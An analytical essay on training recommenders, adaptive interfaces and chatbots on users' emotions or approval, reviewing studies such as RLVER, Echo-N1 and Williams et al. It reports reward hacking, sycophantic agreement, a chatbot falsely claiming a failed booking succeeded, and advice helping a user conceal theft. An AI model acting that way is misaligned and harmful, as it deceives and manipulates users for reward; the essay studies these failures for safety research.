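Clicks are only loosely connected to feelings. Someone may click on a post because it delights her or because it makes her furious, and a recommender scored on clicks earns the same point either way. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed political posts the platform had recommended. Scoring a system on affect has a real advantage here, because the system would lose points for making users feel that way.

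A recommender trained on users' reported feelings would also have a much more direct incentive to influence those feelings than one trained on engagement. Piccardi and colleagues placed short surveys in people's feeds and found that seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing more of them increased anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. A recommender trained on likes would therefore have received little reward for making these people less angry, while one trained on the survey answers would have been rewarded immediately.

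Such a recommender might help its users by hiding pointless insults. It could also score well by hiding a report that their local hospital is closing. Users would feel better that evening, but the hospital would still be closing and they would have less time to object.

The effects on emotion in this experiment were short-lived. After it ended, the researchers asked people how they had felt while using social media that week and found no significant difference. The more lasting influence in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment seems to have come partly through the accounts people chose to follow. A recommender scored on affect might have a similar lasting effect if it led someone to unfollow every account that posts upsetting news, though none of these experiments tested this.

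The simulated recommender's strategy of accepting a loss first could also carry over, depending on how developers define the score. Suppose a system earns a point for every one-point fall in a user's stress reading and loses nothing when the reading rises. It could show her something alarming that raises the reading from 40 to 70, then calm her until it returns to 40. She would be no better off, but the system would have earned 30 points and could start again. If it were scored on the level of stress at each moment instead, alarming her would lower its score.

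## Interfaces that adapt to the user's emotional state

The recommenders in those experiments were not rewarded for improving users' feelings. Researchers have built many other interfaces that respond to feelings, including tutors, games, meditation apps and chatbots, and have tested some on people. The designers usually decided in advance whether the software would act on the user's circumstances or on the user.

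### The closed loop

These interfaces work in a loop. A sensor takes a reading, and software uses it to estimate the user's state. The interface compares the estimate with a target, acts to bring the estimate closer to the target, and takes another reading to see whether the action worked. *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco et al., 2024) calls this the "affective loop". A thermostat controls a room's temperature in much the same way, but a user, unlike a room, can get used to the interface's actions.

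Interfaces that adapt to the user's emotional state come from two overlapping fields, affective computing and physiological computing. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard established affective computing in the 1990s. Physiological computing uses bodily signals as input so that a computer can respond without a command. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (Lin, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reviews 82 virtual- and augmented-reality systems that turn such signals into a display of emotion. A user who sees this display can respond by adjusting her emotional state herself.

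Software that responds to a user's measured emotional state needs a way to choose its actions. *Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*, Wei's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, distinguishes between fixed thresholds and reinforcement learning with the bodily signal as the reward. Fixed thresholds are more stable and easier to understand, while a learned policy is more flexible but harder to inspect and more sensitive to noise.

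*Towards Emotionally and Motivationally Aware Intelligent Systems* (Negoitescu, 2025) reviewed 139 systems published between January 2024 and May 2025. Of these, 92 kept no record of the user and responded only to her current state. The other 47 also used her history, which is not the same as learning which actions improve her state. The review probably misses some systems that do learn this, because it only included systems whose adaptation strategy was at least partly explainable. Only 51 of the 139 papers reported any user testing or feedback.

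### Five points at which to change an emotion

The psychologist James Gross's process model sorts the ways people regulate their emotions by the point at which each one acts. The accountant from the office example could use all five:

1. **Choosing a situation.** She turns down an extra project.
2. **Modifying the situation.** She gets a deadline moved.
3. **Directing attention.** She listens to music so that she stops thinking about the deadline.
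4. **Reinterpreting.** She tells herself that a late report is no disaster.
5. **Altering the response.** She breathes slowly, or hides her frown.

An interface can prompt the user to do any of these or do them for her. The first two change the situation, and the other three mostly change the person. The fifth can also change only the reading, since a camera may register a better mood when she hides a frown, even if she feels as bad as before.

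The model doesn't show which kind of help is best. A grieving person cannot change what happened, so comfort may be all an interface can offer. A student struggling with a worthwhile course might feel better immediately if she dropped it, but regret it later.

### Changing the task

In *SensEmo*, Choksi, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a tutor that aims to keep students curious. A smartwatch measures each student's heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature, and software classifies the student as bored, satisfied, curious or confused. The tutor can then change only the pace or content of the lesson.

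The tutor's policy comes from reinforcement learning, though the tutor did not experiment on each student. The researchers used earlier data to estimate how likely students were to move from one state to another, assigned rewards to those moves, and calculated which action should earn the most over time in each state. The policy simplifies the content when students are confused, enriches it when they are bored and changes nothing when they are satisfied.

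Choksi and colleagues randomly divided 22 graduate students into two groups of 11, one of which used an adaptive tutor. Everyone viewed slides from four 30-to-50-minute lectures on unfamiliar subjects and then took a ten-question quiz. The group with the adaptive tutor scored 40 per cent higher. The groups were small, but the quiz is a useful check because quiz scores were not part of the tutor's reward. A tutor could keep students in a pleasant state by making everything easy, but they would then probably do worse on the quiz.

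The researchers also report that students manually corrected the pace or content about 2.2 times a minute, which they consider low. That rate would mean 66 corrections in a half-hour lecture, which suggests that the tutor often misjudged what students wanted. In a second test, an instructor taught ten students once without live feedback on their emotions and once with it. Quiz scores were higher with the feedback, but that session always came second and used different material. The students were also more confused in that session. Choksi and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of active learning. If so, a tutor that always tried to remove confusion could hold students back.

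Games can change the task in a similar way, by becoming harder or easier as the player's state changes. Barthet and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design whole racetracks. They started with recordings in which players of a rally game had reported how their arousal rose and fell. From these, they built a model that predicts changes in arousal by finding the most similar recorded moments. The designer program proposes a track, an artificial driver completes it, and the program receives

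reward = −(distance between the predicted arousal and the target arousal).

The program learned to raise predicted arousal with loops and alternating turns, and to keep it low with simple straight tracks. Calm tracks were harder to design for some skilled players, who had reported that their excitement kept rising during races. No human drove the new tracks. The program could only arrange pieces of track, and the tastes of its predicted players were fixed.

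An emotion-adaptive game and its live players can influence each other. Negoitescu notes that the designers of one emotion-adaptive game worried that players would fake facial expressions to cheat.

*Learning from Interaction* (Gaspar-Figueiredo, 2023), a plan for a doctoral project, proposes rewarding an ordinary software interface partly for the user's emotions. The reward is a weighted sum of how well the interface matches the user's preferences, how quickly and successfully she completes her task, and the emotion a webcam detects. The system has eight actions. It can choose a list or a grid, dark or light colours, or one of three font sizes, or it can do nothing. The worst it could do is probably choose an attractive layout that slows the user down, and the reward for finishing quickly counts against that. The plan contains no results from users.

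### Changing the person

*EarStreAM* (Hummel, Bertog and colleagues, 2026) presents earphones that soothe office workers. They detect stress from the pulse in the ear and play a guided meditation that a language model writes to suit the user's preferences.

The device follows fixed rules. In its first five minutes, it sets a baseline, giving the user's own readings a weight of 70 per cent and an estimate from her age, gender and fitness a weight of 30 per cent. It starts a meditation if her heart rate stays at least 10 per cent above the baseline while the variation between heartbeats falls by at least 10 per cent, unless she has recently been moving about. It checks her heart rate after each segment and stops the meditation once her heart rate has returned to the baseline.

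These rules respond to the reading regardless of its cause. Suppose the estimate for the accountant is 70 beats per minute, but she puts the earphones in on a tense morning when her heart is beating at 90. Her baseline is then 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 90 = 84. The meditation won't start until her heart rate passes 92.4, and it will end when her rate falls to 84, even though she may still be tense and the deadline causing the tension won't have changed.

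Hummel and colleagues describe a demonstration in which conference visitors can bring on some stress with cold water and mental arithmetic, but they report no study of whether the meditations work. The device does not learn which meditations slow the heart fastest. If a developer added a reward for slowing it quickly, the system could become better at calming people, but it still couldn't remove a cause of their stress, such as a deadline.

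Music is another common way to direct attention or alter a response. Of the systems in Negoitescu's review, 35 recommended music based on the user's emotional state. *Development of a Prototype AI System for Real-time Emotion Prediction*, by Sasaki, Sugisaki and colleagues, describes a prototype that estimates a listener's emotions but does not choose the music. The researchers trained its model on 2,322 ratings from 54 people who listened to music while sensors recorded their brain and heart activity. The model updates its estimate every half-second, using the previous ten seconds of data. The researchers plan to add AI-generated music or images that guide users towards the emotional states they want.

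A wearable can also influence people by misleading them about their own bodies. EmotionCheck, which Jean Costa and colleagues developed in 2016, vibrates on the wrist like a slow heartbeat. In their experiment with 67 people, this false feedback kept anxiety lower than in a control group. The survey *Beyond Mobile Apps* (2019) cites another experiment, which found that a wearable calmed people while they waited to give a speech.

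A system rewarded for low stress would have an incentive to give false heartbeat feedback, because it is quick and cheap and needs no cooperation from a manager. EmotionCheck's designers chose this action themselves, so their experiment shows that it can work but doesn't show that a learning system would discover it.

### Assistants built on language models

Language models give an adaptive interface many more possible actions, because they can generate almost any text. Unlike a change of font size, that text can offer the user a new interpretation of her situation.

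*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a stress-support chatbot with 60 adults for four weeks. Half used a version with access to data from a ring that tracked their sleep, activity and heart. The other half used a version that remembered only past conversations. Both versions drew on a fixed list of 48 skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to tolerate distress, regulate emotions and deal with others. The model followed written instructions and did not learn from whether anyone's stress fell.

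On a 0-to-40 questionnaire, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. Over 12 sessions, stress fell about 2.3 points more with the ring, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.1 points less to 4.8 points more, so there may have been no difference. The researchers did not assign people at random, and the ring group started with somewhat higher stress, which tends to fall back towards the average anyway.

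The ring had a clearer effect on the conversations. Body-related skills made up 14.5 per cent of the suggestions in the ring group and 5.7 per cent in the other group. This was partly by design, since the chatbot's instructions paired some readings with hints such as offering a step to calm the body. Still, it shows how sensor data can make one kind of suggestion more likely without any reward. A chatbot with data on the accountant's pulse but not on her calendar is more likely to suggest slow breathing than a talk with her manager.

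People in the ring group also used slightly more words about the body and health (1.76 per cent of their words, compared with 1.45 per cent). Shimgekar and colleagues think some of this may echo the chatbot. In one conversation, a participant felt guilty about a few unproductive days, and the chatbot attributed their fragile mood to stress and poor recovery. The participant explained that travelling with a partner had used up their energy, so the chatbot's reinterpretation, though perhaps kind, was at best part of the explanation.

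Wei's system, EmotivChat, applies fixed rules to signals from an EEG headset. In one task, people designed a chair or a lamp with an image generator. The software measured excitement and interest for five seconds after each image appeared. From the third round, it edited the existing design if these signals were favourable and otherwise generated a new one. Each person also used a version that ignored the EEG and treated every image the same way.

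Among the 31 people with usable data, ratings of the images were 0.50 points higher on a ten-point scale when the EEG guided the software (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.91). The EEG measure of excitement did not differ significantly. The EEG's contribution is also unclear, because only the adaptive version could switch between editing and starting again. A version that switched at random would have been a better comparison.

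In a second task, 29 people listed ideas in a three-minute chat. The assistant offered empathy and a small hint if the stress reading rose by 5 per cent, and a mild challenge if it fell by 5 per cent. Wei expected this to keep stress steadier, but found no significant difference. In interviews, people tended to describe the adaptive version as more stimulating but sometimes abrupt.

Wei hid the EEG scores from participants because people in pilot tests had judged their own feelings differently after seeing the scores. Experts in *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) recommended more openness. Several said that when a chatbot starts a conversation after a stress alert, it should tell the user what it detected. Both concerns seem reasonable, since an explanation helps the user judge whether the alert is right but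 may also persuade her that she is stressed.

UbiMyTherapist, another prototype, combines a user's medical history, psychological literature and an estimate of her current emotions. *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, the thesis that presents it, compared the full system with three simpler versions of GPT-4o in a 24-person pilot study. The full system improved perceived empathy and personalisation. These are judgements of the conversation, so they don't establish that anyone's life or mood improved afterwards. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*, the team still plans to add live interventions that a smartwatch can trigger.

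Affective Agent, by contrast, can change only the temperature, light and sound in the stressed engineer's room, and separate software checks each change against safety limits. In Gross's terms this modifies the situation, but it leaves the engineer's coding deadline in place. The system also learns the user's preferences, treating one as established after at least 20 pieces of feedback over at least five days. When Mun and colleagues removed this memory in simulation, the system chose the right kind of change in 61 per cent of cases, down from 86 per cent. Their simulated users never rejected a change because of their mood. Real users might, and the system could then learn something quite different from their feedback.

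### Who chose the route

| System | How it picks an action | What it can do | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SensEmo | Policy calculated from earlier data | Change a lesson's pace or content | 22 students, four lectures |
| Racetrack designer | Policy learned from simulated races | Arrange pieces of track | None |
| EarStreAM | Fixed thresholds | Start and stop a meditation | None |
| EmotionCheck | Fixed setting | Imitate a slow heartbeat | 67 people |
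| MEM-STRESS | Language model with written instructions | Talk and suggest one of 48 skills | 60 people, four weeks |
| EmotivChat | Fixed thresholds | Edit or replace an image, or vary its encouragement | 31 and 29 people, one visit |
| UbiMyTherapist | Language model with the user's history | Talk | 24 people |
| Affective Agent | Language model trained on simulated decisions | Change temperature, light or sound | None |

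None of these systems both learned from live users and could choose between fixing a user's problem and soothing the user. SensEmo comes closest to a learned policy that people have used, but it could adjust only the lesson. The chatbots could in principle suggest either a fix or a way to feel better, but they were not rewarded when the user's measured state was good. The tests of SensEmo, EmotivChat and MEM-STRESS ended when people stopped using the systems, so they did not measure lasting change.

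The studies do show that a system could use some of these routes. If a slow vibration on the wrist lowers anxiety, a system that can produce one and is rewarded for low anxiety has an incentive to do so. Whether it would do this instead of helping with the user's problem depends, as in the office example, on how much reward each option brings and how soon.

### A decisive test

A better experiment would let one system use both routes and learn from the results. For example, researchers could hire people for eight weeks of paid office work and give each of them an assistant and a wristband that measures stress. The assistant could pass tasks to a colleague or extend a deadline. It could also play music, send reassuring messages, prompt breathing exercises and decide when to take a reading. Its reward would depend only on the stress reading.

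The researchers would first have the assistant act at random and measure how each action affected later readings. They would use the results to predict which route should earn the most reward over a day or a month, then train the assistant and check whether it chose that route. A comparison group would have an assistant with the same actions and training, but with rewards calculated from another worker's readings. That assistant could not learn to influence its reward, so any difference between the groups would come from the link between actions and reward.

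It would also help to vary how much reward the routes earn. The colleague could take over tasks the same day in one version and only after three days in another. If the assistant switched from moving work to playing music when help became slower, this would be good evidence that it was following the reward rather than a habit from earlier training.

Finally, the researchers would need measures that the assistant never received. These could include the actual workload, missed deadlines, readings from a second sensor at random times, and interviews by someone who didn't know which assistant the worker had. Suppose the rewarded reading fell:

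| Workload | Independent measures of stress | Most likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | Changing the situation |
| Stayed the same | Fell | Changing the person |
| Stayed the same | Stayed the same | Changing the reading |

An assistant could combine these routes, so the researchers would also have to examine its record of actions. Interviewing the workers again a month after removing the assistant would show whether any change in them had lasted. The workers would have to agree to this beforehand, and knowing that the assistant might try to soothe them could affect how well it worked.

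The experiment would need many participants. Shimgekar and colleagues calculate that with 30 people per group, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.74 standard deviations. By the same kind of calculation, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people per group.

With 175 people, ten decisions a day and 40 working days, the assistant would have 70,000 decisions to learn from. That might be enough to learn that music lowers the next reading. But a strategy that takes the whole eight weeks, such as gradually teaching someone not to care about her work, would provide only one complete example per person. If the assistant didn't learn such a strategy from 175 examples, that would be weak evidence that a company's assistant wouldn't learn it from millions of users. Simulated users can supply far more examples without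 putting anyone at risk, but the results then depend on how closely the simulation resembles real people.

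## Chatbots trained on simulated users' emotions

In July 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent trained a chatbot by rewarding it for leaving a simulated user in a good mood (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *RLVER*). The chatbot became much better at this, and its style moved from solving problems towards offering empathy. Like the office assistant, it learned by trial and error to raise an estimate of how its user felt.

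### A language model plays the user

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) introduced the simulated user as a way to test chatbots. A language model, in this case DeepSeek-V3, receives a character's personality and background story, a purpose for the conversation and a hidden aim, such as getting praise. After each chatbot reply, the model infers what the reply meant, whether it suited the hidden aim and how the character would feel. It then raises or lowers the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points and writes the character's next message.

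The conversation ends when the score reaches 100 or falls to 0, or after at most ten turns. The chatbot then receives

reward = final emotion score / 100.

Wang, Ma and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", partly because the simulator writes out its reasons for every change in the score. A reader can check whether those reasons are consistent, but can't compare the score with a person's feelings, because the user is simulated. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish changing a person's feelings from changing only the score.

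The chatbot was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on 500 scenarios and tested it on another 100, which they call the Sentient Benchmark. They used two standard RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and trained each version either to write out its reasoning before replying or to reply directly.

| Version | Average final score | Conversations that reached 100 | Conversations that ended below 10 |
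|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, with reasoning | **79.2** | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4 on the same test. The best version's score on a mathematics test fell from 77.8 to 76.6, so the training did little damage to its other abilities.

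### From solutions to empathy

The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in the chatbot's replies to see how its behaviour had changed. In the best version, "deep empathy" became about eight times as frequent. This strategy includes restating the user's problem and guessing at an unspoken need. Praise also became much more frequent, while advice and problem analysis stayed rare throughout training.

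A language model also placed each version on a scale from −5, for a focus on solutions, to +5, for a focus on empathy. The best version moved across most of the scale, from either −4.5 or −3.3 to about +4.1. The starting point is unclear because the paper gives two coordinates and lists its axes in different orders in the text and the appendix.

These two results do not fit together as well as they first seem to. If advice was already rare at the start, the chatbot cannot have moved along the scale mainly by giving less of it. It seems to have moved mostly by adding empathy and praise.

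There is also some evidence that the chatbot became better at finding solutions. A language model rated five abilities from 1 to 5, and every trained version in the main experiment scored higher than the original on all five. The PPO version that replied directly scored highest on crafting solutions (3.77). The PPO version with reasoning scored highest on empathic depth (3.56) and on insight into the user's concerns (3.44).

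However, the rating instructions define a solution broadly. A reply can score 4 out of 5 by suggesting that the user make hot tea or listen to a favourite song. To score 5, it should be able to keep the user company without giving advice when none is needed. Such replies may be kind and well judged, but they don't have to address the user's problem.

### Two readings of the shift

Wang, Ma and colleagues regard the shift as a success, a move "from shallow solutions to genuine empathy", and their argument is reasonable. Early in training, replies that contained advice lowered the user's emotion score by about 4 points on average. By the end, such replies raised the score in the best version. The chatbot may therefore have learned when advice is welcome and how to give it. People often want someone to understand their trouble before suggesting a remedy.

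A less favourable reading is that the chatbot learned to improve users' moods without helping to solve their problems. If the accountant told it about her impossible deadlines, she would feel better afterwards but still have the same deadlines.

The prompts in the paper's appendix help to test these readings. Before each conversation, a language model writes a background story covering what happened, who was in conflict, which solutions the simulated user has already tried and the current situation. The simulator never updates this story, so the user cannot leave, try the chatbot's suggestion and come back with the result. The emotion score also partly measures how much the user is enjoying and engaging with the conversation, rather than how the user feels about life.

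In terms of the office example, the chatbot has no way to improve a user's feelings by improving their situation. Advice can raise the reward only if the user likes hearing it. A plan that would persuade the accountant's manager to move some of her work gets the same reward as one that sounds just as good but would fail. Frank advice that upsets her today and helps her next week lowers the reward, because the reward doesn't count anything that happens after the conversation.

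The chatbot therefore never had to choose between solving a problem and soothing the user, so the experiment cannot show that it preferred soothing. The experiment shows that training on an emotion score can greatly change how a chatbot treats people, in a setting where their circumstances cannot affect the score, but not that the new style would help anyone.

The simulator similarly fails to account for promises the chatbot can't keep. In one sample conversation, colleagues have rejected the user's idea at a meeting. The version that replies directly suggests getting something to eat together, offers to go through a document that night and promises to be there clapping at the next presentation. The simulated user thanks it for the support, but a real user would eventually notice that the chatbot had not come to the presentation.

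### What the simulated users wanted

The favourable reading would be stronger if the simulated users had only wanted someone to listen. The researchers assigned the hidden aims as follows:

| Hidden aim | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Hear that they were not at fault | 66 |
| Receive deep empathy | 64 |
| Have someone listen | 63 |
| Receive praise for what they did | 57 |
| Reflect on their own part and grow | 66 |
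| Have someone analyse the underlying problems | 66 |
| Understand why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Get advice that really helps | 58 |

The first four aims call for comfort or approval, and the other four call for analysis, reflection or advice. Each group accounts for 250 scenarios, yet advice and analysis stayed rare.

A possible reason, according to the appendix, is that the standard simulated user may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't address the hidden aim. Every user also had the same overall purpose of satisfying emotional needs by talking. The chatbot was similarly instructed to improve a friend's mood or become closer to them. The instructions for the commercial models in the comparison also mentioned providing help.

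Wang, Ma and colleagues also built a more demanding user, who reveals less and responds well only when the chatbot explicitly addresses the user's hidden aim. With this user, the best version's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. This suggests that part of the original score came from encouragement unrelated to the user's aim. But the demanding user also gives the chatbot less information, which would lower the score anyway.

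Training with the demanding user did not help. The version with reasoning scored 66.4 on the standard test, and its ability to craft solutions declined. The researchers think most of its practice conversations went badly before advice would have been appropriate.

Sixty-six users wanted to hear that they were not at fault, and the chatbot could please them by saying so, whether or not it was true. The paper does not report how often the chatbot agreed with users who had in fact done something wrong. *Position* warns that a model rewarded for affirmation can confuse supporting someone's feelings with endorsing their beliefs, and rewarding a chatbot for telling users what these 66 wanted to hear directly encourages that confusion.

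On balance, the less favourable reading describes the reward better, because the reward did not depend on whether advice worked, and half of the users wanted more than comfort. But "leaving the problem alone" overstates how much the chatbot's behaviour changed. The original chatbot also rarely gave advice, and users were more receptive to the advice the trained chatbot still gave.

### How far the judge shaped the result

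DeepSeek-V3 played the user and set the emotion score in both training and testing, and it also labelled the chatbot's strategies. The chatbot could therefore have learned what raises DeepSeek-V3's scores in particular. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) calls this possible mismatch with real people the "simulator gap". The simulator's scores correlate with an established questionnaire about relationships, which is some evidence that they are valid. That evidence is weaker once a chatbot has been trained to raise the scores, since it may have found replies that score well but would not please a person.

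The chatbot improved much less in an outside test. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, ran the released chatbot on EQ-Bench3, in which a different language model judges how well a chatbot handles difficult social situations. It scored 61.8 out of 100 overall, compared with 60.1 for the original model. The result deserves some caution because the two benchmarks use different scales and cover different situations, and the researchers were comparing the chatbot with their own. Still, it suggests that much of the rise from 13.3 to 79.2 was specific to the kind of user the chatbot had trained with.

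On the same test, the chatbot showed no sign of having lost practical skill. Its rating for combining emotional understanding with practical guidance rose from 11.4 to 12.4 out of 20. Its rating for warmth rose about as much, from 10.4 to 11.5.

### When the task can succeed or fail

A booking assistant is a fairer test because it can please a user and still fail to make the booking. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to search a database for what a simulated user wanted and book it if required.

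Their emotional reward measures relative improvement. The assistant writes several possible replies to the same message, and the simulated user reacts to each with a positive, neutral or negative emotion, worth +1, 0 or −1. Each reply then receives

reward = (its score − the average score) / the standard deviation of the scores.

If four replies score +1, 0, 0 and −1, for example, their rewards are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This reward covers only the user's next reaction. A separate reward covers the whole conversation and depends on whether the assistant completes the task and how efficiently.

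The researchers trained assistants based on two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. They tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment is the user's average emotion on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Reward used in RL | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion only | 49.0% | **0.404** | 49.8% | **0.345** |
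| Task only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both | **58.0%** | 0.352 | **51.2%** | 0.316 |

Training Llama on emotion alone made simulated users happier, but the share of their tasks it completed fell by almost six percentage points. That drop is unlikely to be an accident of which conversations were tested, though another training run might have turned out differently. The assistant also left out or invented details more often, with its error rate rising from 1.50 to 2.19 per cent. Feng and colleagues suggest that it could please the simulated user with an incomplete or false reply.

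With Phi, however, the same reward raised both sentiment and task completion, so an emotional reward doesn't always draw a system away from the user's problem. A user who gets the right hotel is usually pleased, so completing the booking is one way to earn the reward, though the two models seem to have learned different ways to earn it.

Adding the task reward gave the highest completion rate with both models, but lower sentiment than training on emotion alone. Real users also tried the Llama version trained on both rewards. They rated their mood afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for a version without any emotional training or RL, and said it had given them everything they needed in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent. These differences are small for about 100 ratings each. No real users tried the version trained on emotion alone, which would have been the most informative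 here.

### Gaming the measure of empathy

Reward hacking means raising a reward without doing what the designers wanted. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found several forms of it while training a companion chatbot on rewards for empathy and for sounding human. When they used a general-purpose language model to judge whether replies sounded human, the reward kept rising while the replies grew strange. A judge they trained themselves saw each reply without the rest of the conversation, and it favoured natural phrasing that made little sense in context. Another reward model, which scored each reply for quality, had learned to give longer replies higher scores, and the chatbot soon wrote replies of the maximum permitted length.

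The researchers reduced the problem by judging whether each reply was better than a reasonably good reference reply. With the reward model that favoured length, hacking then began after about 4,000 training samples instead of about 3,000. An empathy judge that reasoned about the user's needs before comparing the replies gave steadier results. In all these cases, the chatbot changed the reading by exploiting mistakes in the judge, and there was no live user to influence.

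Zhang, Sun and colleagues also criticise the simulator behind RLVER for using one language model both to play the user and to score the conversation. In their test, one model directs the story, another plays the user and a third scores the conversation. Their chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 scenarios, while the model they started from succeeded in none. The scoring was not fully separate from the training, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring and had generated the reference replies for training.

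To succeed in this test, a chatbot must move the simulated user towards psychological balance by helping them think differently, feel supported or find the will to act. The director can introduce new events, so the story is less fixed than in RLVER. But a chatbot can succeed even if the user's problem is no closer to being solved.

The clearest evidence for the less favourable reading comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who trained a chatbot in January 2026 with

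reward = empathy + λ × (quality − 1).

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Empathy is the harmonic mean of three ratings by a language model, which judges how well the chatbot understood the user, how well it expressed that understanding and how much better the user would feel. A single low rating pulls this mean down sharply. Ratings of 1, 1 and 0.2 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.73. Quality is an imagined bystander's rating of how clear, accurate and free of flattery the reply is. The number λ sets how large the penalty is for a low-quality reply.

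With λ at or near zero, the chatbot drifted towards fawning replies that did not really solve the user's problem. Removing the bystander raised its warmth on EQ-Bench3 from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered its rating for practical emotional intelligence from 13.4 to 12.5. The chatbot did best overall with λ at 0.5. A much heavier penalty made it cautious and slower to learn empathy.

The changes in the ratings are modest, and the ratings came from language models. But this comparison changes only the reward, unlike the main RLVER experiment. It suggests that rewarding empathy alone can make replies warmer but less practically helpful. The bystander's judgment is only a partial remedy because it is based on how a reply reads, without any test of whether the advice works.

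Human ratings do not necessarily show whether a reply makes users feel better or resolves their conflicts. In a study with 68 participants, Wang, Zheng and colleagues asked which reply could better solve the situation, and explained this as making users feel better or resolving conflicts. Participants could prefer a reply for either reason, so their answers do not distinguish between the two.

A related experiment trained models for warmth directly, without an emotion score. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warm models made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the original models on ordinary test questions. When the user also stated a false belief and expressed an emotion, the gap grew to 12.1 points. If training on users' moods makes a chatbot warmer, it may also make the chatbot less accurate, especially for upset users.

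### Rewarding each reply

More recent designs reward a chatbot during the conversation as well as at the end. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each reply that leaves a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the final outcome. This makes it easier to learn which replies helped, but the chatbot can also earn reward by making the user want to keep talking, even if the user feels no better.

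*MICA* (2026) treats the user's unmet needs for empathy as a distance from zero and rewards each reply for reducing it. Unlike the stress score that ignored rises, this reward need not encourage a chatbot to upset people so that it can comfort them. Suppose the distance goes from 10 to 6, up to 8, then down to 3. If increases are penalized as much as decreases are rewarded, the rewards are 4, −2 and 5, which add up to 7, the overall improvement.

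*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against using the same criteria throughout a conversation, because a user may first need reassurance, then understanding, and then practical guidance. Changing the criteria in that order would strengthen a chatbot's incentive to offer advice once the user is ready for it. But to reward advice for working, the simulator would also have to let the user's problem change. It could have the accountant speak to her manager as the chatbot suggested, return a week later with the manager's answer, and only then report how she feels.

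## Chatbots trained on user approval

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' approval without estimating anyone's emotions. Users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers reward the chatbot for replies like the ones they approved. These ratings cost nothing to collect and suit a company that wants satisfied customers.

Approval is closely related to an affect reading because it also comes from a person the system can influence. If the accountant asks a chatbot about her deadlines, the reply can change what she feels and believes before she rates it:

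reply → user's feelings and beliefs → rating → reward

The user gives approval deliberately, unlike a pulse reading, but she usually rates advice before she knows whether it works, and she can judge only what she sees. Like clicks, approval can also reward a system for making her feel worse. For example, if the chatbot agrees that her manager is persecuting her, she may end the conversation angrier and still give it a thumbs-up.

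### Four kinds of conversation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on approval from simulated users. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. To imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the researchers trained the chatbot after each round on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

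| Setting | Starting conversations | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | Supporting a harmful desire, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the desire and help the user act on it |
| Booking | 12,800 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | 25,600 | The user taking a harmful step and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users took the step |
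| Politics | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The original chatbot had been through safety training and behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on user approval and became more extreme as that training continued. In one therapy example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem is thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot calls this a temporary loan and explains how to keep colleagues from noticing.

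The booking setting separates a user's approval from her interests most clearly. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error. The chatbot can please her by making her believe she has a ticket. It can also weaken her wish for one, such as by asking whether she really wants to visit New York in this weather. Both replies change what she believes or wants without getting her a ticket. However, because the chatbot could not have made the booking, the experiment doesn't show that it would have chosen to lie if it could have succeeded.

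Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering" because the chatbot mostly exploits the way users already respond, without changing their preferences deeply or for long. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a chatbot exploiting existing weaknesses than about one slowly teaching someone not to care about her job. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

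The results were not peculiar to one model. Problematic behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

### Singling out susceptible users

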